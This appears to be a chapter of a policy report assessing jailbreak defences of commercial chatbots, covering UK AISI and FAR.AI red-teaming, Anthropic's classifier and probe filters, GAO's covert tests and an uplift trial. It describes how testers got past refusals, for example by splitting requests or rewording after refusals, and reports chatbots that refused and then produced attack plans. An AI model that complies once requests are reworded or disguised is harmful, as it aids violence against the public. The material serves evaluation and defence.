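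UK AISI's universal jailbreaks are better evidence for the supporters' claim. But a jailbreak that takes an expert many hours, and that the provider can then block, is a smaller problem than permanent access to a model without refusals. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models give defenders time to prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widely available. It estimates from outside data up to late 2025 that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. CAISI found a similar gap for GLM-5.2, which performed level overall with a US model released six months earlier, and in hacking with one released four months earlier. If dangerous abilities spread at the same pace, safeguards on closed models may delay misuse by months rather than years.

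A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can still choose when to do so. According to NIST, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. The article also suggests that open models may be less of a threat than people fear. On 41 exploit tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.

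Better models can do more in hacking and weapons work, so delaying the release of their weights is a more plausible defence against those uses than against incitement. Copies of Vicuna, the 2023 model that answered most of Chu and colleagues' terrorism questions under attack, are still in circulation.

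## Expert attacks on commercial systems and their layered defences

A fixed list of jailbreak prompts is a poor test of a closed model because the provider may already have trained the model against those prompts. Expert red teamers study each refusal, change the attack and try again. They can also measure how much time, skill and money a successful attack takes.

### How long experts take

UK AISI has worked with leading AI companies to attack their safeguards. In December 2025 it published how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two unnamed systems released six months apart. It took 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second. A British government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

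That ratio rests on one test of each system, and another expert might have needed two hours or 20 hours for the second. The expert broke the first system with a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes mostly measure the time needed to find and apply that weakness. The second system required a new attack, which takes more skill. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its expert did.

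Seven hours of work might deter someone acting on impulse, but probably not an organised group with a skilled member. UK AISI cautions that these times measure how long it takes to make a model comply, not whether a novice could use the answers.

The institute links the improvement to extra layers of protection, including OpenAI's deliberative alignment, Anthropic's filters and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. Not every company has made the same progress, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Experts also broke the same model much faster with requests unrelated to biology. Even within a single category of misuse, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

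More capable models were not reliably harder to break. For each model, UK AISI compared the average success rate of attacks from a public contest with the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPQA scores explained less than a tenth of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). UK AISI thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters most.

### What an attack costs

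FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated the monetary cost of attacks on four companies' flagship models in June and July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. The software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer chose another 500. The forbidden requests covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking. The researchers attacked every model through its provider's service, where the provider can add its own filters.

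Trying all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests and four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so Timm and colleagues screened the combinations in stages. A combination first had to succeed on four of eight requests about a subject, then on half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75 per cent of all 72. They call a combination universal if it passes the last stage for at least one subject.

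| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

When an expert chose the combinations instead of their being picked at random, the share that worked rose from 6 to 77 per cent on Grok and from 2 to 46 per cent on Gemini. The expert mostly did better on the subjects where random combinations already did well, so expertise seems to have saved effort without exposing a different kind of weakness.

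In its simplest form, the price calculation is

average cost = cost of testing one combination / share of combinations that work

If a test costs $4 and one combination in 16 works, finding a universal jailbreak costs $64 on average. Timm and colleagues also correct for jailbreaks that largely duplicate each other. Their prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would spend. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI says $58 is enough for an attack on Grok that works on every subject tested. The technical report doesn't support this, because $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works on at least one subject, and most of those found at random worked on only one.

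Finding no jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If one combination in every 1,000 worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still find none 37 per cent of the time (0.999^1000). The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so that rate would mean over 100,000 working jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make a rate of one in 1,000 less likely, but they can't rule out a lower one.

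UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, while two models withstood FAR.AI's attacks. Differences in method and timing help to reconcile these results. FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance and left out methods that adjust to the target's responses, so its test falls between a benchmark and full expert red teaming. A model could pass it and still be jailbroken by a patient expert. The two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks are also newer than those in UK AISI's report, which covers models released up to October 2025.

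FAR.AI's automated judge probably made the counts too low. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, it wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of failed jailbreaks as successes but missed 23.6 per cent of real successes. An attack that worked on 90 per cent of requests would therefore score about 69 per cent on average, below the 75 per cent threshold. The judge did not check whether answers were accurate. Timm and colleagues doubt that checking accuracy would change the ranking, and cite recent research in which the loss of accuracy caused by jailbreaks, known as the jailbreak tax, disappeared as models became more capable.

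### What companies and outside testers report

Companies publish their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates static jailbreaks, which are prompts that testers prepare in advance, from multi-turn ones, in which the attacker can respond to what the model writes. Multi-turn tests are closer to what an expert does.

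*OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, by the Chinese journalist 鲍, summarises the card that OpenAI published in October 2026 for two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. Both resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget OpenAI tried. GPT-6 Sol's score for safely handling requests about severe biological and chemical threats rose from 0.954 to 0.980. If the score is the share of safe answers, unsafe answers fell by more than half, from 4.6 to 2.0 per cent. Scores for hacking requests stayed about the same. OpenAI compared these models only with its own earlier ones, so the results don't show how they compare with competitors' models.

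A system can have no known severe jailbreak while the model inside it still makes mistakes. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1, which it evaluated alongside Fable 5.1, rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website.

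The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found a larger difference in refusals with and without safeguards. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. Some requests asked for help evading biosecurity screening. With OpenAI's biology filters off, an early version rarely refused these requests, although earlier models had refused them in similar tests. With the full safeguards on, every version refused them.

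SecureBio got access on October 26 and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set even without the filters, and released the model on November 17. A test of the finished product alone would have missed the fault because the filters masked it. Anyone who got past the filters would then have faced little further resistance on this subject.

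Independent results for Google's models are less favourable. Besides FAR.AI's findings on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gray Swan's November figures show that known attacks worked more often on Gemini 4 Neon than on GPT-6.2 Astra. The two tests measure different things, so they can't show whether Google narrowed the gap between July and November.

### Filters trained on written rules

The best documented filters are Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They learn from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to write many sample prompts and answers. Anthropic then has some of the samples translated and others reworked in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains two filters on the result. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer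 as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. If a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can revise the rules and generate new training examples.

Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical, and a filter is easier to make robust if it can block many harmless requests too.

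Anthropic then built a more practical version and tried it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. Without the filters, 86 per cent of the prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With them, 4.4 per cent did. The filters therefore let through about one in 20 of the attacks that the model's own training had failed to stop:

0.86 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04

Multiplying the layers' failure rates like this works only if the second layer's rate is measured on attacks that have already beaten the first. Suppose refusal training and a filter each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1 per cent of attacks will beat both, but if the same disguises work against both, as many as 10 per cent could.

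The practical version used 23.7 per cent more computing than an unprotected model. Its refusal rate was also 0.38 percentage points higher in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, which is few enough to be due to chance. If the increase is real, it would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected version of Claude for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got answers to all eight, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

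The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. But a real attacker can take longer than a week. The 3,700 hours are not comparable with UK AISI's seven hours, because they are the combined total for many people of differing skill, who averaged 11 hours each.

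### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Further red teaming found a weakness in checking prompts and answers separately. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent, or get an answer whose meaning was clear only to someone who had seen the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that such attacks also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74 per cent of a set of difficult science questions without an attack, but only 49 per cent under one attack and 32 per cent under another. By the usual formula, the jailbreak tax was 34 and 56 per cent respectively. The gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

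Their solution was a filter that reads the answer together with the prompt. It cut the rate of serious breaks by more than half but needed 50 per cent more computing than the previous filters. To reduce the cost, they had a cheap filter look at every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a stronger filter. The average cost per exchange is then

cost = c₁ + s × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first filter, c₂ the cost of the second, and s the share of exchanges that the first passes on. In an early design the first filter cost about a third as much as the second and passed on 10 per cent of exchanges. If the second filter costs 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43.

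The final design replaces the first filter with a linear probe, which calculates a score from the protected model's own activations:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are activations, and the w's and b are numbers set during training so that harmful exchanges score higher. The model already computes its activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. It forwards 5.5 per cent of exchanges, which reduces the total to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. The system averages the scores over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't block a harmless answer.

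When an exchange reaches the second stage, the system combines the probe's score and the stronger filter's score with nearly equal weights. The two tend to make different mistakes, and in tests they caught more attacks together than either did alone. The impossibility proofs for filters also rest partly on the assumption that the filter can't look inside the model, which isn't true of the probe.

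Red teamers attacked four versions of the system. In the table, a break is serious if one attack got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Serious breaks | Attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
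| One filter that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version clearly needs the least extra computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the figure at about 1 per cent, compared with 23.7 per cent in 2025. It is less certain that the final version is also the most robust, because its lower rate of serious breaks could easily be luck. If it broke as often as the two-stage version without a probe, 198,000 independent attempts would produce 1.7 serious breaks on average, and one or none nearly half the time.

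The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on which earlier version is used for comparison. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop, from the 0.38 per cent it measured in 2025 to 0.05 per cent. The version with separate filters in the table refused 0.073 per cent, and the drop from that figure is about a third. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. These figures also count everything the filters blocked in ordinary traffic, which may include some harmful requests.

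Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours of red teaming. Bounty hunters had also failed to find one for the two-stage version without a probe, but experts outside the bounty found one with considerable effort and automated tools. An unclaimed bounty is therefore limited evidence that no universal jailbreak exists, since the rewards and rules affect who takes part and how hard they try.

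In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks adapted to each defence had beaten 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

These results are strong evidence against any claim that a filter is unbreakable. They are weaker evidence of how often attacks succeed in normal service, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A provider can also look for accounts that repeatedly trigger its filters, and may find an attacker before the attack succeeds. How well this works depends largely on how many alarms the provider has to investigate and how many of them are false.

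### False alarms and unequal protection

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others:

true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000

Only 95 of about 1,095 alarms, or 8.7 per cent, are for harmful requests. The filter is very accurate by most standards, yet it flags more than ten harmless requests for every harmful one. If only ten of the million requests were harmful, the ratio would be more than 100 to one.

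Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm the filter prevents and the cost of its mistakes. If p is the chance that a flagged request is harmful, H the harm from answering a harmful request and F the cost of blocking a harmless one, blocking does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × F

With p at 8.7 per cent, H has to be more than about 10.5 times F, and it almost certainly is for a request that could contribute to a biological weapon. Few people outside specialist work need the same information, so a company can block many such requests without annoying most of its customers.

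In other subjects, harmful requests look more like ordinary ones. Programmers ask about security flaws every day, and novelists, historians and content moderators have reasons to ask for violent rhetoric. Suppose a filter for incitement also catches 95 of 100 harmful requests but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It raises about 10,000 false alarms, and blocking is worthwhile only if H is more than 105 times F. A propaganda leaflet also usually does far less harm than a working weapon, so the false alarms and the lower harm both favour a lighter filter. Companies therefore have good reason to defend some categories harder than others, though this doesn't show that they have chosen the right categories.

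The same reasoning fits UK AISI's observation that misuse with few harmless counterparts may be easier to defend against. It may also fit FAR.AI's results for two versions of Grok. Ten of the expert's combinations counted as universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none did on Grok 4.5, while the numbers for the other four subjects stayed about the same or rose. Some combinations may still have been universal for biology on Grok 4.5, because the judge missed about a third of real successes in that subject. An attack that worked on every biology request would have scored only about 67 per cent on average, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. But the researchers used the same judge for both versions, so the drop is still evidence that defences in biology improved.

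Companies can also make each false alarm less disruptive. In Anthropic's two-stage system, an alarm from the probe only leads to a closer check. Of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the second stage and about 500 would end in a refusal. For hacking, Anthropic had Fable 5 pass flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so programmers flagged by mistake still got an answer. But security specialists also got only the older model's abilities, and Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's hacking tests.

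Repeated alarms from one account are stronger evidence than a single alarm, but weaker than multiplying the false-alarm rates would suggest, because false alarms aren't independent. If they were, a harmless user would have a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the filter with two particular requests in a row, but a virologist may ask similar questions all day and set it off repeatedly. An account's history therefore helps most in subjects that few people work on legitimately, which are also where filters work best.

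None of the expert times and prices above is specifically for incitement. Timm and colleagues argue that developers have put most effort into defending against biological weapons and hacking, so a model that fails in those areas is probably weak elsewhere too. A model that holds up in those areas may still be weak elsewhere, because a filter trained on rules about weapons does nothing to stop a call to violence. OpenAI updated GPT-6's safety training on violent content as well as on biology and hacking, according to 鲍, but that strengthens only the model's own refusals.

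## Covert tests by auditors, journalists and campaigners

Companies usually know about expert red teaming and often commission it. Covert testers open ordinary accounts and don't announce the test, so the provider has no reason to treat them differently from other customers. *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026 by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes one such test. In the spring, GAO investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, taking less than 12 hours with each.

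### How GAO ran the test

Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, requested the study. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO consulted experts and then chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Neither scenario involved requests for propaganda or calls to violence, so the results don't cover incitement.

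*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) is a commentator's detailed account of the full GAO report. GAO picked the four platforms from survey and web-traffic data on American use. It randomly assigned two to each scenario and labelled the four A to D, without publishing which letter belonged to which company. Random assignment stopped the investigators from giving a platform the scenario in which they expected it to do worst. The results can't be used to rank the platforms, because none faced both scenarios and all four tests ended the same way.

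The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. All four platforms refused these prompts. The investigators then based each new message on the previous answer and used what GAO calls common techniques for bypassing safeguards. GAO didn't publish the techniques. The investigators started with free accounts and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits.

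The stock prompts' failure isn't surprising, since developers can train their models against published text. The improvised messages were closer to the adaptive attacks that have beaten most published defences. But an investigator posing as a novice still knows where to find test prompts and which techniques to try. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The 12 hours are also hard to compare with UK AISI's expert times, which measure the search for a universal jailbreak.

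According to Brinsa, GAO fixed its stopping rule in advance. The investigators would finish with a platform as soon as its answers looked as if they might work, and would give up if 24 working hours passed without such an answer. Setting a time limit beforehand makes the result more convincing, because a team without one can keep going until something works and never has to record a failure.

### Refusals that didn't last

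GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, removal of information and account suspension. Some of these came too late to be useful. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account after testing ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day. GAO couldn't tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which relays reporting by the broadcaster MS NOW, mentions only one platform that erased part of a conversation.

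News outlets disagreed over how to describe this. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), an automated comparison of 11 outlets' coverage, points out that according to the written report, the safeguards triggered before investigators circumvented them. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, told reporters that the safeguards "failed". Both descriptions are accurate, but they suggest different repairs. If a model doesn't detect dangerous requests, its developer has to train it to recognise them. These models refused at first, then answered when the investigators reworded their requests, so a provider could give more weight to earlier refusals in the same conversation or account.

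Such a rule would also catch innocent people, who often rephrase a harmless question after it sets off a filter. To the provider, this looks like the start of an attack. The subject of the question helps to separate the two cases. Few people have a legitimate reason to keep asking how to carry out a bombing after several refusals, but many more have reasons to keep asking about weaknesses in the electrical grid, including the engineers who maintain it.

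### How GAO and the BBC checked the answers

Most jailbreak studies rely on a judge that reads only text. GAO's investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. They also visited suggested locations, confirmed that suggested materials were on sale and checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities. They built nothing, and Brinsa notes that safety and time constraints kept GAO from verifying every step.

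Brinsa reports that GAO uses "viable" to mean that someone could probably act on a plan based on the chatbot's answers. A viable plan would not necessarily succeed, since success would also depend on factors such as the weather and the police. Site visits revealed errors or obstacles at locations in two cases, according to Mascaro (2026) in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, an Associated Press story.

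These mistakes show that the chatbots presented false details as fact, which could make an attacker fail. But the investigators found the mistakes by visiting the sites, and an attacker could do the same. An error in a map is easier to find and correct than an error in technical instructions, which may go unnoticed until it causes an accident. The site visits are therefore better evidence about the locations than about the instructions, for which GAO relied on expert opinion.

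In a test the BBC published on December 8, 2026, licensed specialists built a working device from chatbot answers. This is stronger evidence that the answers were correct than any judge's score, because vague or false instructions would probably have failed. But the specialists may have filled gaps or corrected mistakes without noticing, so the test is weaker evidence of what an untrained person could do. Measuring what the chatbot contributed would require testing novices as well as specialists, and nobody could safely let novices try this.

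### What four runs can show

GAO tested each platform once, and The Stochastic Parrot reports that GAO said the sample was not statistically significant. The test shows that each platform could fail but gives very little information about how often each one would.

Suppose an investigator working under GAO's rules has a probability p of succeeding against a given platform. A single success is compatible with almost any value of p, since even at p = 0.05 it would happen once in 20 tests. If all four platforms had the same p and the tests were independent, the probability of four successes would be

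P = p × p × p × p = p⁴

At p = 0.3, the chance of four successes out of four is less than 1 per cent, and it reaches 5 per cent only when p is about 0.47. GAO's four successes therefore make it unlikely that such investigators would usually fail, as long as the assumptions hold. They probably don't hold exactly, because the platforms differ and investigators who had learned what worked on one could have used it on the next. One platform could also have a much lower p than the others without this showing in GAO's results.

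GAO still had good reason to test this way. A single success refutes a claim that a platform's safeguards prevent this kind of misuse, and four long conversations checked by experts may be more informative than thousands of unchecked answers. Comparing companies, or this year's models with next year's, would require many runs on each platform.

### What the companies replied

In its letter to GAO, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It added that it couldn't verify GAO's findings, according to Mascaro. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, wrote that they were continuing to improve their safeguards.

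Anthropic's complaint stems from how much GAO withheld. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO removed specific results and model information from its report to prevent misuse, but shared its findings with the companies on request. Withholding the details from the public seems right, since they would help attackers more than readers. But a summary of findings may not be enough for a company, which needs the conversations themselves to find out which safeguard failed, fix it, and check whether GAO judged the answers fairly.

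Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three (0.9 per cent) fell short of its current policy. So low a count seems hard to reconcile with a viable attack plan. The three answers may have contained the most important part, or the investigators may have assembled the plan from answers that were each acceptable alone, as in attacks that split a request. OpenAI and GAO may also have applied different standards, and OpenAI has an interest in a low count.

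Whichever explanation is correct, the share of faulty answers is a poor measure of safety in a long conversation, as Hagendorff and colleagues' ten-turn attacks also showed. A plan can be spread over dozens of exchanges, so a reviewer has to read the whole conversation to judge whether it helped an attacker. Automated filters can miss such a plan, even if they read each answer together with its prompt.

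According to Raw Story, SpaceXAI objected that GAO had used a paid American account, which the company says has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. Lighter moderation may be reasonable for most paying customers, since they are easier to identify, but an attacker can also buy a subscription. If paid accounts get lighter moderation, GAO's choice of account was realistic, and the objection describes a weakness in the safeguards more than a fault in the test.

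### The missing comparison with a search engine

The companies' most important objection, again in Raw Story's account, is that GAO had no control group to show whether someone could have found the same material with a search engine. GAO agrees that the information wasn't new. Its claim is that the platforms could turn it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The time saved is

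time saved = hours needed without the chatbot − hours needed with it

GAO measured only how long its investigators took with the chatbot. If that was 12 hours, the chatbot saved them eight hours if an equally good plan would have taken 20 hours with a search engine, and 188 hours if it would have taken 200. GAO's estimate of "weeks or months" may be sensible, but the companies are right that the test doesn't establish it.

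A better design would give the same scenario and deadline to two groups of investigators, one with a chatbot and one without. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group had written them. The trial would have to account for the AI-written answers that search engines now often show above their results, since the control group might see them. Researchers have run trials with control groups for some other kinds of dangerous knowledge.

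A test doesn't need a control group to show that a model answered a request its developer wanted it to refuse. All four companies prohibit the planning of violence, and their platforms refused at first but then complied. Establishing how much the answers would help an attacker does require a control group. Hassan's warning that an AI-assisted attack is a question of "when, not if" depends largely on how much they would help. The GAO test offers expert opinion on this but no measurement.

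Time may also be the wrong measure for some attackers. A patient person with months to prepare gains little from finishing the research in a day, but someone who is acting on an impulse, or who would have given up halfway through the reading, could gain a great deal. An average from a controlled test might not show this difference, so the test would also need to record how many people in each group failed to finish.

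### A larger test with plainer requests

Campaigners and journalists had tested more platforms several months earlier. In March 2026, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the broadcaster CNN published a study of 10 chatbots, covering 18 scenarios and 720 responses. SOFX reported the main result under the title *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, accused technology companies of "choosing negligence in pursuit of so-called innovation".

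OpenAI dismissed the study's method as adversarial tactics designed to bypass safeguards. However, the study seems closer to a test of plain requests from a false identity than to a measure of how well chatbots resist jailbreaks. A false identity alone doesn't make a prompt a jailbreak, or every undercover test would count as one. The invented users were also teenagers planning violence, which gives a chatbot more reason to refuse. A jailbreak's cover story normally does the opposite, by supplying a respectable purpose or a character who ignores the rules.

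This matters when comparing the study with GAO's, whose results do concern jailbreaks. The platforms GAO tested refused the opening prompts and answered only after the investigators worked around the refusals. When a chatbot helps without a workaround, the more likely explanation is that its developer never trained it to refuse that kind of question, or that it failed to connect the question with what the user had already written. Making it more resistant to role play or disguised wording would not fix either problem.

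The two results may also contradict each other less than they appear to. GAO's opening prompts came from published sources that developers know well, and a model can refuse a familiar test prompt but answer a less familiar question on the same subject. The four platforms' refusals of these prompts were therefore weak evidence that they would refuse other plain requests about violence.

With 720 responses, CCDH and CNN could report results for each product, which GAO did not attempt. If they divided the responses evenly, each chatbot gave 72, or four in each scenario. The usual margin of error for a rate p measured on n independent responses is

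margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a chatbot that helped half the time, 72 responses give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. But responses in the same scenario are likely to resemble each other. If all four responses in each scenario matched, the study would in effect have only 18 observations per chatbot, and the margin would be about 23 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a chatbot that nearly always helps from one that usually refuses, but not to rank the chatbots in between.

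### Who publishes, and how soon products change

Covert testers choose what to publish, and most have some reason to prefer an alarming result. A broadcaster wants a story, and a campaign group wants new rules. Cisco, which published a test of multi-turn attacks about biological weapons in July 2026, sells AI security products. These motives do not make the results false, and the companies whose models are tested have at least as strong an interest in playing them down. But because testers may report selectively, the number of attempts matters. If a tester tries 20 unrelated attacks that each have a 10 per cent chance of working, at least one will probably succeed, and a report that describes only the success would make a fairly resistant product look defenceless.

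GAO does well on this point because it reported all four of its tests and set the time limit beforehand. Many readers probably missed how limited those tests were. The Stochastic Parrot compared the coverage and found that outlets varied in how fully they reported GAO's own caveats, including that the details weren't novel and that each platform was tested once.

Products also change faster than auditors publish. GAO tested in the spring (ABC News gives the month as April, Raw Story as May), dated its report October 16 and released it a month later, when the results were about six months old. ABC News reports that all four companies told GAO they had since improved their models and safeguards. Several companies gave a similar reply to CCDH and CNN.

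Those assurances are plausible, but Timm and colleagues' results from June and July support them better for Anthropic and OpenAI than for Google and SpaceXAI. Those results also came from attacks fixed in advance, whereas GAO's investigators succeeded only after they began to improvise.

Retesting is the obvious way to check whether a developer has fixed a weakness, and the BBC did retest after its original investigation. But if a chatbot refuses the exact messages that worked before, its developer may have fixed the underlying weakness or may only have trained it to recognise those messages, as OpenAI seems to have done with well-known forum prompts in 2023. It is fairer to start a new conversation under the same rules and let the tester improvise. GAO could repeat its test this way, using the same scenarios and 24-hour limit, and run it several times on each platform.

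Hassan plans hearings on AI safety early in 2027. According to Raw Story, she favours a ban on releasing models that lack adequate safeguards, a duty on companies to report illegal activity to the police, and a continuing process for updating protections. GAO's results give some support to the last proposal, since common techniques still worked on four leading products. The results are less useful for deciding which safeguards are adequate. A rule that safeguards must withstand every determined tester would have kept all four products off the market, while a rule based on the share of acceptable answers might have passed ChatGPT, which scored 99 per cent.

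## Trials and case records on whether the material helps anyone

GAO and the BBC asked specialists whether chatbot answers could work, but neither measured how well people would have done without a chatbot. Uplift is the gap between those two outcomes. If a share p₁ of people succeed at a task with a model, and a share p₀ succeed with other sources such as a search engine, then

uplift = p₁ − p₀, or, as a ratio, p₁ / p₀

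If 30 per cent of people succeed at a task with a model and 20 per cent succeed without one, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. Observing people who use a model gives only the first rate (p₁), so researchers need a control group to measure the second (p₀). They also need to assign people to the groups at random, because those who choose to use a chatbot may be more skilled or more determined than those who don't.

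### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with language models blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines. (This team is different from the Hong and colleagues who wrote *SoK*.)

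Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks modelled virus production, with a harmless virus as a stand-in, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with access to models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without access (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models multiplying it by more than two and a half.

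The range is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, they calculate the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that models made no difference, though it counts against a very large effect.

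The clearest sign of help came in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but the researchers tested several tasks in two ways, so one positive result could be due to chance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these steps are not independent, since anyone who gets stuck early in a task also misses its later steps. After seeing the results, the researchers built a statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated a typical success ratio of 1.42 for people with models relative to those without, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

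Chat records suggest the gain was small because the models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, errors a novice could not easily spot. Their step-by-step guidance for growing cells was usable. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because video shows the hand movements. Over the eight weeks, trust in the models fell among participants who used them and rose among those who didn't.

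The trial tested the value of the answers, not jailbreaks. The researchers used models with the safety filters off, and the tasks were harmless. Someone who had to jailbreak a model first might get worse answers because of the jailbreak tax. On the other hand, the models are now old. Participants started with o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and that warning applies more strongly at the end of 2026 than when they wrote it.

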